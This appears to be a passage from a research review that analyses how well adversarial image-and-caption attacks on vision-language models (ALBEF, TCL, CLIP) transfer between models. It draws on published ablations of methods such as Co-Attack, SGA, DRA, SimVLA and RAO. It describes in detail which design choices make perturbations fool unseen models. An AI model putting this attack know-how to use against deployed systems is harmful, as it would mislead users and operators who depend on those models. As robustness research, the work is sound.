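|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.26% | 56.93% | 59.26% |
| 0.5 | 92.25% | 61.10% | 64.62% |
| 0.8 | 91.30% | 66.47% | 67.13% |
| 0.9 | 91.89% | 70.06% | 70.88% |
| 1.0 | 89.46% | 63.93% | 66.92% |
| 1.5 | 88.72% | 61.60% | 64.50% |

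Success on ALBEF was 100% in every row, with the same number of steps and the same budget, but the success rate on CLIP-ViT varied by 13 points. The amount of overfitting therefore depends on the direction of the updates as well as on how long the attack is optimised on one model.

The exact optimum is less convincing. Removing the whole component instead of 90% of it lowered the result on CLIP-ViT by 6 points, while increasing the share from 1.0 to 1.3 lowered it by only another 0.4. The mechanism gives no reason to expect such a sharp peak, so the 70.06% may partly reflect chance or tuning on these models. The evidence that some correction helps seems stronger. Yu and colleagues tried five kinds of reference picture, including plain grey with noise, and all of them gave at least 65.89% on CLIP-ViT, about 9 points more than no correction.

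On TCL, the target most like ALBEF, every level of correction slightly lowered the attack's success rate. The size of the drop is uncertain, because Yu and colleagues report 91.89% on TCL in the ablation but 97.68% for the same settings in their main results. If the lower figure is right, DeBias-Attack did worse on this pair than SA-AET, which reached 96.20%.

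## Whether cross-modal guidance itself lowers transfer

The disputes over captions, clean pictures and optimisers are mostly about how an attacker should use cross-modal guidance. But guidance might reduce transfer no matter how the attacker uses it, because it fits the picture and caption to each other on a single model. The most direct test compares Sep-Attack, which uses no guidance, with Co-Attack, which uses the altered caption to guide changes to the picture.

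Guidance usually makes an attack stronger on the source model. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on Flickr30K, it raised attack success on text retrieval at R@1 from 64.00% to 73.80% on CLIP-ViT and from 65.70% to 70.60% on ALBEF. On MSCOCO, however, it lowered success on ALBEF from 60.54% to 58.84%.

In *CoGA* (2025), Wu, Lin and colleagues give an example in which a model kept answering a question about a picture correctly until the attacker used guidance.

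Neither of these comparisons covers transfer. Zhang and colleagues tested only the source model. Wu and colleagues also tested other models, but only with the guided version of their attack. Its success rate in text retrieval, averaged over R@1, R@5 and R@10, fell from 92.20% on ALBEF to 28.93% on TCL and 9.23% on CLIP. Without results for an unguided version, we can't tell how much of that fall is due to guidance.

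### The apparent cost

Lu and colleagues tested both attacks on other models. The table shows the R@1 text retrieval results on Flickr30K with ALBEF as the source model, including results for each attack's captions paired with the original images.

| Model attacked | Sep-Attack | Co-Attack | Sep-Attack's captions only | Co-Attack's captions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF (source) | 65.69% | 77.16% | 11.57% | 9.18% |
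| TCL | 17.60% | 15.21% | 12.64% | 9.38% |
| CLIP-ViT | 31.17% | 23.60% | 29.33% | 20.98% |
| CLIP-CNN | 32.82% | 25.12% | 32.69% | 22.48% |

The results for the complete attacks look like clear overfitting. Co-Attack does 11 points better than Sep-Attack on ALBEF but worse on every target model. On both CLIP models, it does worse than Sep-Attack's captions alone.

Co-Attack's weaker captions explain its lower transfer better than cross-modal guidance does. Its captions alone trail Sep-Attack's by 3.3 points on TCL, 8.4 on CLIP-ViT and 10.2 on CLIP-CNN, while the complete attacks differ by less, at 2.4, 7.6 and 7.7 points. Co-Attack alters the caption before the image, so the guidance it uses to alter the image cannot have weakened the caption.

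The captions differ partly because Sep-Attack here targets ALBEF's separate embeddings, while Co-Attack targets its joint one. Each embedding includes a vector for each image patch or piece of text and a summary vector for the whole input. Sep-Attack targets only the summary vectors. Lu and colleagues also ran an unguided attack on all the vectors in the joint embedding. That attack's captions alone reached 26.75% on CLIP-ViT and 30.27% on CLIP-CNN, below Sep-Attack's captions but well above Co-Attack's.

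According to Zhang and colleagues' description, Co-Attack and an unguided attack on the joint embedding should choose the same words, so the remaining gap suggests a difference in code or settings.

### Comparisons with matching captions

With TCL as the source, Co-Attack and the unguided joint-embedding attack do seem to produce the same captions. Their captions have identical success rates on TCL and ALBEF at R@1, R@5 and R@10, in both text and image retrieval. Comparing the two attacks therefore comes close to isolating the effect of guidance on the image. The table gives their success rates at R@1, with text retrieval before the slash and image retrieval after it.

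| Attack computed on TCL | TCL (source) | ALBEF | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 61.96 / 71.74 | 19.29 / 35.17 | 26.75 / 41.37 | 30.78 / 43.53 |
| With guidance | 78.08 / 87.43 | 22.94 / 40.13 | 27.98 / 41.46 | 30.78 / 44.19 |

Cross-modal guidance raises attack success on the source model by about 16 points and does not lower it on any target model. But in Lu and colleagues' main comparison, where the target embeddings differ, Co-Attack does worse than Sep-Attack in text retrieval, by 3.4 points on CLIP-ViT and 2.6 points on CLIP-CNN.

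CLIP has no joint embedding, so both attacks target the same embeddings when CLIP is the source model. With CLIP-ViT as the source, guidance raised attack success in text retrieval from 79.75% to 93.25% on CLIP-ViT itself, from 9.59% to 10.57% on ALBEF, from 11.38% to 11.94% on TCL and from 30.78% to 32.52% on CLIP-CNN. With CLIP-CNN as the source, success rose by 3.3 points on the source and by less than half a point on each target.

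Testing the altered images with the original captions removes any effect of changing the text. The next table shows text retrieval success at R@1 without and with cross-modal guidance. The unguided attacks on ALBEF and TCL target the full joint embedding.

| Source model | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 35.97 → 75.50 | 1.79 → 4.64 | 7.12 → 7.24 | 9.83 → 10.09 |
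| TCL | 4.38 → 5.94 | 52.05 → 72.50 | 7.73 → 7.85 | 9.32 → 9.71 |
| CLIP-ViT | 2.50 → 2.50 | 4.85 → 5.27 | 70.92 → 87.73 | 5.36 → 7.66 |
| CLIP-CNN | 2.09 → 1.98 | 4.00 → 4.74 | 1.10 → 1.84 | 86.46 → 88.12 |

Cross-modal guidance increases the adversarial images' success on the source model by up to 40 points, but changes their success on target models by no more than 3 points. The only drop is 0.11 points. This is overfitting in the sense that a large gain on the source model brings almost no gain on other models, but it does not show that guidance makes transfer worse.

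The choice of embedding also affects transfer. Images from an unguided attack on ALBEF's full separate embeddings succeeded on TCL 5.48% of the time, slightly more often than the guided ones.

The CLIP columns are probably weak evidence about transfer from ALBEF and TCL. Images altered on those models succeed 7% to 8% of the time on CLIP-ViT, while images altered on CLIP-CNN succeed less than 2% of the time. This gap is more likely to come from resizing than from better transfer, because it would be surprising if ALBEF's perturbations transferred to CLIP-ViT better than another CLIP model's. Images from ALBEF and TCL have to be shrunk before the test, which can change the ranking even if the perturbation has no effect.

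Resizing may also explain a discrepancy in the caption tests. Co-Attack and the unguided attack appear to produce identical captions from TCL, but on the CLIP models Co-Attack's text retrieval scores are 1.5 to 2.2 points lower. The difference in image retrieval is 3.7 to 5.1 points. If Lu and colleagues used resized pictures in one set of tests and the originals in the other, the scores would differ only in transfers between models that need different picture sizes, as they do here. Differences of a few points on CLIP are therefore weak evidence for or against guidance.

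### Why the reruns disagree

Other researchers have repeated the comparison, with mixed results. The table shows attack success on text retrieval at R@1 with ALBEF as the source model, first for Sep-Attack and then for Co-Attack.

| Test | ALBEF (source) | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Flickr30K, 2/255 | 65.69 → 77.16 | 17.60 → 15.21 | 31.17 → 23.60 | 32.82 → 25.12 |
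| Lu and colleagues, MSCOCO, 2/255 | 82.60 → 79.87 | 32.83 → 32.62 | 44.03 → 44.89 | 46.96 → 47.30 |
| Ren and colleagues, Flickr30K, 2/255 | 69.45 → 69.86 | 18.55 → 18.65 | 29.82 → 29.57 | 32.24 → 32.44 |
| Gao and colleagues, Flickr30K, 8/255 | 95.72 → 97.08 | 39.30 → 39.52 | 34.11 → 29.82 | 35.76 → 31.29 |

Ren and colleagues found almost no difference between the attacks with and without cross-modal guidance. Both attacks appear to target the summary vectors of the separate encoders, which would remove the mismatch in Lu and colleagues' comparison. But guidance added only 0.41 points on ALBEF, the source model, so it can hardly have changed the attack, and the test cannot show much about whether guidance lowers transfer to other models.

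Guidance may have had little effect because ALBEF's separate encoders do not place matching pictures and captions close together. Wu and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.03 between clean pictures and texts in ALBEF on a visual entailment dataset, compared with 0.32 in CLIP on Flickr30K. If a picture's embedding is already almost perpendicular to its caption's, pushing the two apart may not give the attacker a very useful direction.

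Ren and colleagues' results with CLIP-ViT as the source are more informative, because guidance raised success on the source from 78.65% to 91.66%. Success also rose on all three targets, by 0.62 points on ALBEF, 0.64 on TCL and 2.04 on CLIP-CNN. These results agree closely with Lu and colleagues' results from the same source.

Gao and colleagues did find that Co-Attack lost more than 4 points on both CLIP models. In image retrieval on CLIP-ViT, it succeeded 38.92% of the time, compared with 43.17% for BERT-Attack alone. Weaker captions could again be responsible. On TCL, a stronger picture attack may have made up for them. With the larger budget, unguided changes to the picture alone succeeded 24.03% of the time on TCL, compared with 3.06% in Lu and colleagues' tests.

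Other results from Gao and colleagues also suggest differences in implementation. In their tests, Co-Attack with CLIP-ViT as the source succeeded on that model only 78.53% of the time, while Lu and colleagues reached 93.25% with a quarter of the budget. With TCL as the source, Co-Attack did worse than Sep-Attack on all four models. Success fell even on TCL itself, from 99.58% to 91.68%, so Co-Attack had not overfitted to its source model.

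On MSCOCO, Lu and colleagues found that guidance raised the attack success rate on text retrieval in 11 of 12 transfers across four source models, and lowered it by 0.21 points in the other. The largest gain was from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN, where the rate rose from 43.11% to 55.08%. Ren and colleagues found a much smaller gain for the same pair, from 53.62% to 55.33%, so the size of the benefit, like that of the harm, is uncertain.

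Mixing results from different runs can also make guidance appear to lower transfer. He and colleagues report the same Co-Attack figures at R@5 as Lu and colleagues, but different Sep-Attack figures. In their MSCOCO results, guidance seems to lower attack success on text retrieval from 36.03% to 28.33% when transferring from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT. Compared with Lu and colleagues' Sep-Attack figure of 27.60%, the same Co-Attack result is a small gain.

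### Momentum and random resizing

Another test by Lu and colleagues seems to show more directly that Co-Attack overfits. Besides random resizing and padding, they tried adding momentum to the image step of both attacks. The table shows attack success rates on text retrieval at R@1, with ALBEF as the source model.

| Attack | ALBEF (source) | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep-Attack | 65.69% | 17.60% | 31.17% | 32.82% |
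| With momentum | 58.81% | 16.02% | 23.07% | 26.56% |
| With random resizing | 56.41% | 16.75% | 24.17% | 25.54% |
| Co-Attack | 77.16% | 15.21% | 23.60% | 25.12% |
| With momentum | 64.86% | 25.40% | 24.91% | 26.31% |
| With random resizing | 47.03% | 22.23% | 25.64% | 26.95% |

With momentum, Co-Attack loses 12 points on ALBEF and gains 10 on TCL. Random resizing has a similar effect. This is what one would expect if the original perturbation depended on details specific to ALBEF and both changes reduced that dependence. Neither change helps Sep-Attack, which suggests that the unguided attack had less overfitting to remove.

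However, the lower success on ALBEF does not by itself show that momentum removed overfitting. Zhang and colleagues found that momentum also weakened an unguided attack that changed only the image. Success on the source model fell from 66.10% to 61.20% for ALBEF and from 56.20% to 48.10% for CLIP-ViT. Momentum may simply slow an attack limited to ten steps, because earlier gradients keep influencing its direction.

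Sep-Attack may also have failed to benefit from momentum because its images had so little effect on TCL to begin with, succeeding only 3.06% of the time on their own. Co-Attack's images were only slightly more successful on their own, at 4.64%, but guidance may have given them a useful direction that momentum could strengthen.

Sep-Attack's results on CLIP are harder to believe. Momentum affects only the picture, yet it appears to lower success on CLIP-ViT by 8 points, to well below the 29.33% reached with the captions alone. The captions probably changed between the runs. The results with momentum look much more like those of another unguided attack that Lu and colleagues tested, which targets the full separate embeddings instead of the summary vectors. Without momentum, that attack reached 16.86% on TCL, 25.40% on CLIP-ViT and 26.82% on CLIP-CNN.

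If that is the right baseline, momentum lowers text retrieval success by 0.3 to 2.3 points on the targets and raises image retrieval success by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Momentum would then have little effect on the unguided attack, which would still contrast with Co-Attack's 10-point gain on TCL.

That gain suggests that plain Co-Attack partly overfits to ALBEF. But Co-Attack with momentum also transfers to TCL better than Sep-Attack does with or without momentum, which is evidence that guidance doesn't inherently lower transfer.

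### When the picture guides the caption

Co-Attack tests guidance in only one direction, from the altered caption to the picture. SGA also uses the picture to choose the caption's words, which Co-Attack does not do on CLIP. Comparing the two attacks' captions therefore shows what guidance from the picture adds.

Lu and colleagues tested captions from SGA and Co-Attack with unaltered images. With CLIP-CNN as the source, SGA's captions succeeded more often than Co-Attack's on CLIP-CNN itself (36.27% vs. 30.40%), but about equally often on CLIP-ViT (26.50% vs. 26.99%), ALBEF (7.82% vs. 7.72%) and TCL (9.59% vs. 9.69%). With CLIP-ViT as the source, SGA's captions gained 3.4 percentage points over Co-Attack's on CLIP-ViT, nothing on CLIP-CNN and about half a point each on ALBEF and TCL. The guided captions therefore fit the source more closely without transferring noticeably better.

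Wu and colleagues found that a picture can strongly guide the choice of caption on the source model. CoGA alters the picture first, then scores ten or more candidate texts by how far each is from the altered picture and how close it stays to the original text. On ALBEF, increasing the weight on distance from the picture from 0 to 0.7 raised visual entailment success from 31.51% to 36.51%. Some of this gain may come from less faithful wording, because the higher weight also reduces the emphasis on staying close to the original text.

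The evidence does not show that cross-modal guidance generally lowers transfer. When the caption guides changes to the image, success on the source model often rises by more than ten points while transfer changes little, and the clearest drops in transfer coincide with weaker captions. The evidence that guidance lowers transfer is stronger when an altered image guides the choice of words, as in Ren and colleagues' tests of SGA's second text attack.

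## Which changes restore transfer

Attackers have tried to reduce overfitting by optimising the perturbation over more varied inputs and by loosening the link between the altered picture and the altered caption, for example by using the clean picture to choose the final word. Most complete attacks combine these remedies with other improvements, so the most useful experiments change only one part of an attack.

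In these experiments, when ALBEF is the source model, more varied pictures generally help most against TCL, which has the same architecture as ALBEF, while changing how the attacker chooses the final word generally helps most against the two CLIP models.

### Adding resized copies of the picture

Gao and colleagues ran SGA with and without its image augmentation, which uses resized and slightly noisy copies of the picture. They used ALBEF as the source model and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives R@1 attack success rates on Flickr30K, with text retrieval before the slash and image retrieval after it.

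| Model attacked | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF (source) | 99.90 / 99.95 | 99.90 / 99.98 |
| TCL | 70.07 / 71.67 | 87.88 / 88.05 |
| CLIP-ViT | 30.55 / 39.88 | 36.69 / 46.78 |
| CLIP-CNN | 32.31 / 42.54 | 39.59 / 49.78 |

The copies improved transfer to every target, while success on ALBEF stayed at its maximum. In text retrieval, they removed about 60% of the attack's failures on TCL but only about 10% of those on the CLIP models.

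The gains from augmentation on CLIP still matter because, without them, SGA had almost no advantage there over BERT-Attack alone. It beat BERT-Attack only in text retrieval on CLIP-ViT, by little more than a point. Augmentation gave it a lead of 3.6 to 7.4 points in both retrieval directions on both CLIP models.

Some of this improvement may come from the captions, since SGA's third stage uses the altered picture to choose the final word. When Shen and colleagues tested RAO with only the picture altered, the input transformations more than doubled the attack's text retrieval success from CLIP-ViT to TCL. More varied inputs can therefore improve the transfer of the pixel changes themselves.

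### Choosing the word with the clean picture

In DRA and SA-AET, the attacker chooses the final word using a weighted mix of the clean picture and the last two altered pictures. Gao and colleagues varied these weights for DRA, and Jia and colleagues repeated the test for SA-AET. For each weight on the clean picture, they tried two to five ways of dividing the rest between the altered pictures. The table gives text retrieval success at R@1, averaged over those divisions, with ALBEF as the source model and a budget of 8/255.

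| Weight on the clean picture | DRA: TCL | DRA: CLIP-ViT | DRA: CLIP-CNN | SA-AET: TCL | SA-AET: CLIP-ViT | SA-AET: CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90.24% | 42.01% | 45.85% | 96.10% | 52.44% | 52.97% |
| 0.4 | 91.20% | 45.09% | 48.60% | 96.81% | 54.05% | 55.33% |
| 0.6 | 91.32% | 46.22% | 49.38% | 96.45% | 55.42% | 57.18% |
| 0.8 | 90.52% | 45.95% | 49.40% | 96.68% | 54.91% | 56.39% |

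The attacker uses the weights only after finishing the image, so any effect must come from the choice of words. Raising the clean image's weight from 0.2 to 0.6 added 3 to 4 points on both CLIP models in both attacks, and about 1 point or less on TCL. Text retrieval success on ALBEF was 99.9% in every case.

The published percentages for CLIP-ViT change in steps of about 0.12 points, which implies that the model originally matched about 815 of the 1,000 photographs correctly. DRA's gain of 4.2 points is therefore about 34 more photographs. Dividing the remaining weight differently changed DRA's result on CLIP-ViT by at most 0.6 points for any given weight on the clean picture, so the 4.2-point gain is unlikely to be noise.

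The second-to-last altered picture has been through one fewer optimisation step than the final one, so it should fit the source model slightly less closely. On CLIP-ViT, both attacks did better at all four weights when all the remaining weight went to this earlier picture rather than the final one, although the difference was only 0.1 to 1.6 points. On CLIP-CNN, neither choice was consistently better.

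Transfer to CLIP-ViT seems to level off, not peak, as the clean picture's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.8. For DRA, the drop amounts to about two photographs, while SA-AET's image retrieval success rises slightly, from 63.66% to 64.33%. Gao and colleagues argue instead that transfer falls again when the weight is too high, because the altered pictures then have too little influence.

Neither test includes a weight of 0, which is SGA's rule, or a weight of 1, which would ignore the altered pictures. Still, changing the weight within the range Gao and colleagues tested accounts for much of DRA's advantage. DRA beat SGA by 9.6 points in text retrieval on CLIP-ViT, and raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.6 alone added 4.2 points. On TCL, DRA led by 3.7 points, and the same change added 1.1. This fits their ablation, in which the new caption objective mattered more on CLIP and the triangle of pictures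 mattered more on TCL.

### Deleting the second text attack

Leaving out SGA's third stage is a simpler way to stop the altered picture from influencing the final word. In the test by Ren and colleagues described earlier, this made SGA fit ALBEF less closely but transfer better to CLIP-ViT.

They also removed the stage from DRA and SA-AET and tested all three attacks on three targets with a budget of 2/255. For each target, they reported four success rates, at R@1 and R@10 for both text and image retrieval. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

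| Attack | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | TCL | All twelve results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | +2.4 | +5.5 | +0.7 | +2.9 |
| DRA | +0.2 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| SA-AET | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that deleting the stage benefits all three attacks on average, but their figures show a small loss for SA-AET. Deletion does cut each attack's running time by about 4% to 6%.

The smaller benefit for DRA and SA-AET fits the bias explanation, because deletion raises the clean picture's weight only from 0.6 to 1 in those attacks, versus from 0 to 1 in SGA. The explanation is incomplete, though, because DRA still gained 3 points on CLIP-CNN.

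The same results also let us separate the effect of the pictures from that of the words. SGA and DRA choose their first set of altered captions in the same way, so when the attacker stops there, any difference between the two attacks should come from their pictures. SA-AET is slightly harder to compare because its projection may also affect which words the attacker chooses. The next table shows each attack's lead over SGA, averaged over the same four success rates.

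| Lead over SGA, in points | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRA, all with the third stage | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| DRA, all without it | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| SA-AET, all with the third stage | 4.7 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| SA-AET, all without it | 1.7 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Without the third stage, DRA barely outperforms SGA. At this budget, then, its triangle of pictures seems to contribute very little, and most of its advantage comes from choosing better words. The triangle may matter more at 8/255, the budget in Gao and colleagues' ablation, because blending in the clean picture changes a larger perturbation more.

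SA-AET keeps most of its lead on TCL but loses most of it on the CLIP models. Its changes to the image attack therefore help mainly against TCL, the model most similar to the source, as SGA's resized copies of the image did.

### Separating the two effects of stage order

Adding a second text attack as a third stage also weakens Ren and colleagues' own attack, SimVLA, which normally alters the caption and then the picture. The attack's success rate on text retrieval with CLIP-ViT fell from 52.52% to 45.77%. The drop was similar, from 50.67% to 45.28%, when they replaced SimVLA's optimiser with ordinary PGD, so it does not depend on how the attacker optimises the picture.

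This result helps explain the earlier stage-order test, in which reversing the stages changed the guidance for both the picture and the final word. The three-stage version changes only the word's guidance, so it separates the two effects. The table shows text retrieval success at R@1 with ALBEF as the source model.

| Version of SimVLA | Captions that guide the picture | Picture used for the final word | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | TCL |
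|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture first | Clean | Altered | 41.60% | 49.94% | 62.44% |
| Three stages | Altered | Altered | 45.77% | 51.78% | 62.65% |
| Caption first | Altered | Clean | 52.52% | 56.69% | 63.65% |

In text retrieval on CLIP-ViT, guiding the picture with altered captions adds about 4 points, and choosing the final word with the clean picture adds almost 7. On CLIP-CNN, they add about 2 and 5 points. In image retrieval, guiding the picture adds more than choosing the word, with gains of 5.5 and 3.6 points on CLIP-ViT and 4.4 and 3.2 on CLIP-CNN. On TCL, both effects are close to zero, apart from a 1-point gain in each retrieval direction.

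Ren and colleagues' explanation of the order effect and the bias explanation therefore both seem partly right. Loosening the link between the two inputs does not always help, because using the altered caption to alter the picture improves transfer, while using the altered picture to alter the caption reduces it.

The size of each effect is less certain, because the calculation assumes that the three-stage and picture-first versions choose their final words in the same way. If the added text attack uses BERT-Attack's original method, which uses only the caption to choose which word to replace, some of its negative effect comes from replacing SimVLA's better method.

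The published table for the order test also contains mistakes. Its caption lists picture-first as the default order, but the discussion and SimVLA's main results both show that the default is caption-first. The table also lists SimVLA's image retrieval success on CLIP-ViT at R@10 as 42.86%, while the main results list it as 33.32%.

### How far the remedies go in complete attacks

Deleting a stage closes only a small part of the transfer gap with better attacks. In Ren and colleagues' tests with ALBEF as the source, SGA averaged 43.3% at R@1 over both retrieval directions and all three targets. Deleting its third stage raised this to 47.5%, while SimVLA reached 62.0%. Most of the gap must therefore have other causes, such as how SimVLA selects the word to replace.

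Shen and colleagues give the same average for attacks computed on each of the four standard models, again with a budget of 2/255.

| Attack | Picture used for the final word | From CLIP-ViT | From CLIP-CNN | From ALBEF | From TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | Altered | 29.40% | 25.83% | 43.77% | 45.75% |
| DRA | Mostly clean | 30.15% | 26.96% | 48.81% | 49.78% |
| SA-AET | Mostly clean | 31.06% | 27.32% | 51.34% | 52.22% |
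| SimVLA | Clean | 41.79% | 40.97% | 61.98% | 61.18% |
| RAO | Clean | 56.16% | 47.48% | 71.05% | 68.53% |

The attacks that rely more on the clean picture transfer better from every source. But with a CLIP model as the source, switching from SGA's rule to DRA's adds only about 1 point, while switching from SA-AET to SimVLA adds more than 10. Greater reliance on the clean picture can't explain most of the larger gain. SimVLA and RAO also search more carefully for the word to replace, and RAO takes its substitutes from a different list.

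RAO's results also suggest that an attack can transfer well without a close fit between its two altered inputs. From CLIP-ViT to TCL, its pictures alone succeeded in text retrieval 13.91% of the time and its captions alone 20.13%. If the two succeeded independently of each other, at least one would succeed 31.2% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.1391) × (1 − 0.2013) = 0.312

The full attack reached 33.83%. In image retrieval, the same calculation gives 51.5%, and the full attack reached 53.00%. Most of RAO's transfer on this pair could therefore come from two attacks that each work separately, with only a small gain from combining them.

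Yu and colleagues tested strong versions of both remedies at the larger budget of 8/255. GLEAM adds diversity by warping the image, while their DeBias-Attack removes an estimate of the source model's bias from each update. The table shows text retrieval success at R@1.

| Source and target | SA-AET | GLEAM | DeBias-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF to TCL | 96.20% | 96.27% | 97.68% |
| ALBEF to CLIP-ViT | 55.84% | 66.92% | 70.06% |
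| TCL to ALBEF | 98.73% | 98.17% | 93.43% |
| TCL to CLIP-ViT | 56.03% | 66.11% | 68.10% |
| CLIP-ViT to ALBEF | 36.40% | 51.83% | 61.52% |
| CLIP-ViT to TCL | 39.05% | 50.32% | 65.02% |

GLEAM's gains over SA-AET are all on pairs of dissimilar models. In the SGA experiments, resized copies helped mainly on TCL, but a richer set of transformations can evidently help on CLIP too. GLEAM comes within about 3 points of DeBias-Attack on transfer from ALBEF and TCL to CLIP-ViT, although it does not explicitly correct for bias.

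The correction seems to matter more when CLIP-ViT is the source, where DeBias-Attack leads GLEAM by about 10 points on ALBEF and 15 on TCL. The correction also accounts for nearly all of DeBias-Attack's lead over SA-AET when attacks transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, since the two perform about equally well without the correction.

### Confounds in the comparisons

The contrast between TCL and CLIP could also arise because the two models differ in how vulnerable they are to each kind of attack. Changing a word misleads CLIP much more easily than TCL, and perturbed images from ALBEF have little effect on CLIP. A better choice of words would therefore make attacks more successful mainly on CLIP, and a better image attack would do so mainly on TCL, even if similarity to the source model made no difference. In most of the ablations, ALBEF is the only source and TCL is the only similar target, so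 both explanations predict the same results.

Repeating the stage deletion with CLIP-ViT as the source would help show whether its effect depends on the similarity between the source and target models or on the target's sensitivity to words. If it depends on similarity, deleting the stage should help more on ALBEF and TCL than on CLIP-CNN. If it depends on sensitivity to words, deletion should still help most on CLIP-CNN.

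The smaller effects could also be due to chance. Ren and colleagues used a single random seed. With about 815 photographs, a success rate of 36% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Comparing two attacks on the same photographs is more precise, but SA-AET's average loss of 0.3 points is still indistinguishable from zero.

Some of their figures also differ between tables. When SimVLA chooses the word to replace from the caption alone, its text retrieval success on CLIP-ViT is 41.60% in one table and 42.94% in another. DRA's image retrieval success on TCL appears as both 56.40% and 57.40%. Differences of a point or less are therefore weak evidence, even when their direction fits a theory.

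Differences between research groups can be much larger. In text retrieval at a budget of 8/255, Gao and colleagues found that DRA beat SGA by 46.26% to 36.69% when transferring from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, while Ren and colleagues found 44.79% to 42.94%. The two groups' results differ mostly for SGA, so DRA's apparent advantage depends heavily on how well each group's version of SGA works.

The weight tests also have a selection problem. Gao et al. and Jia et al. chose the weight of 0.6 based on success on the same target models and dataset that they used for their main results. A real attacker with no access to the target could not tune the weight this way. The plateau between 0.6 and 0.8 makes the problem less serious, because an attacker who guessed any weight in that range would have done about as well.

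## Whether the findings hold for other models, tasks and perturbation sizes

Most of the evidence on overfitting comes from attacks computed on ALBEF and tested on three other models on one task, retrieval. Attacks designed to overfit less usually keep their advantage in retrieval with other source models and larger perturbations, although the size of that advantage varies widely. On other tasks and on chat models, the ranking of the attacks sometimes reverses, probably because those tests depend more on the picture alone or the caption alone.

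### Source and target models

Shen and colleagues published results for every pair of the four standard models. The table gives R@1 success rates on Flickr30K for RAO, their attack, which uses past gradients to widen the search, at a perturbation budget of 2/255. Text retrieval is before the slash and image retrieval is after it.

| Source | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
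| ALBEF | 99.69 / 99.77 | 74.71 / 79.76 | 62.33 / 69.88 | 67.18 / 72.45 |
| TCL | 69.13 / 76.36 | 100 / 99.90 | 61.84 / 67.11 | 66.41 / 70.33 |
| CLIP-ViT | 32.01 / 49.91 | 33.83 / 53.00 | 100 / 99.97 | 83.52 / 84.67 |
| CLIP-CNN | 25.23 / 42.24 | 26.34 / 46.93 | 68.96 / 75.19 | 100 / 100 |

In text retrieval, RAO succeeds 69% to 75% of the time when transferred between ALBEF and TCL, but only 25% to 34% of the time when transferred from a CLIP model to either of them. Attacks from ALBEF and TCL to the CLIP models succeed about twice as often as attacks in the other direction.

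Much of this asymmetry may come from how easily a changed word misleads CLIP. Ren and colleagues ran SGA and BERT-Attack, which changes only the caption, on every pair. The table gives the text retrieval results at R@1.

| Source and target | BERT-Attack | SGA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF to TCL | 12.75% | 45.84% | 33.1 |
| ALBEF to CLIP-ViT | 29.20% | 32.39% | 3.2 |
| CLIP-ViT to ALBEF | 9.18% | 12.41% | 3.2 |
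| CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN | 30.40% | 38.44% | 8.0 |

SGA succeeds almost three times as often from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT as in reverse, but its success rate is 3.2 points above that of BERT-Attack, which changes only the captions, in both directions. In image retrieval, the gap is smaller from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT (0.9 points) than in reverse (4.8). These gaps only roughly measure what perturbing the images adds, because SGA and BERT-Attack don't always choose the same words. Still, they suggest that perturbed images transfer poorly between the two models in either direction.

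Which attack transfers better depends partly on the source model, so a ranking from one source may not hold for another. In tests by Shen and colleagues, SADCA, which relies on varied crops and joined captions, had an average black-box success rate of 46.72% when the adversarial examples were made on CLIP-ViT, compared with 41.79% for SimVLA. When they were made on CLIP-CNN, SADCA's rate was 32.35% and SimVLA's was 40.97%.

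RAO had the highest success rate on every pair. Its average lead over the best earlier attack ranged from 4.8 points with CLIP-CNN as the source to 8.3 with CLIP-ViT. The SimVLA figures match those published by Ren and colleagues to two decimal places, so they are probably copied from that paper. If so, part of RAO's lead over SimVLA could come from differences between the two groups' set-ups.

Ren and colleagues also tested a fifth retrieval model, BLIP, which can write captions as well as match them. With ALBEF as the source model, the attack success rate on text retrieval was 36.07% for SGA, 37.18% for DRA, 43.31% for SA-AET and 57.18% for SimVLA. The methods rank in the same order as on the standard models, but DRA leads SGA by only about 1 percentage point.

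### Different features as a limit on transfer

Even an attack that avoided overfitting might transfer poorly if the target model relied on different features. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) make this argument in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, using universal attacks, which add the same perturbation to every picture and insert the same word into every caption. All the attacks they tested lost much of their effect on unseen models, and they concluded that the models rely on distinct features.

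A drop in success cannot establish this, because overfitting would also cause a drop. Comparing several targets is more informative. The table shows text retrieval success at R@1 for the paper's attack, HRA, with CLIP-ViT as the source and a budget of 12/255. HRA uses "future-aware momentum", which combines the current gradient with the previous one and with estimates of the next few. The first four targets are other versions of CLIP.

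| Target | Full attack | Picture only | Full attack without future-aware momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 76.63% | 67.43% | 67.69% |
| CLIP with ResNet-101 | 77.39% | 65.52% | 66.67% |
| CLIP with ViT-B/32 | 54.97% | 28.34% | 41.35% |
| CLIP with ViT-L/14 | 61.84% | 36.81% | 39.26% |
| ALBEF | 40.98% | 20.33% | 34.10% |
| TCL | 52.37% | 24.34% | 48.79% |

The picture-only results all come from one perturbation, so the amount of optimisation is the same for every target. The variation in success, from 20% to 67%, must therefore reflect differences between the targets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar training objectives help transfer, since HRA transfers better from CLIP-ViT to other CLIP models than to ALBEF or TCL. Architecture seems to matter less than expected. The perturbation was made on a vision transformer, yet it works far better on the two convolutional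 networks than on the other two transformers. The convolutional versions may simply be easier to attack.

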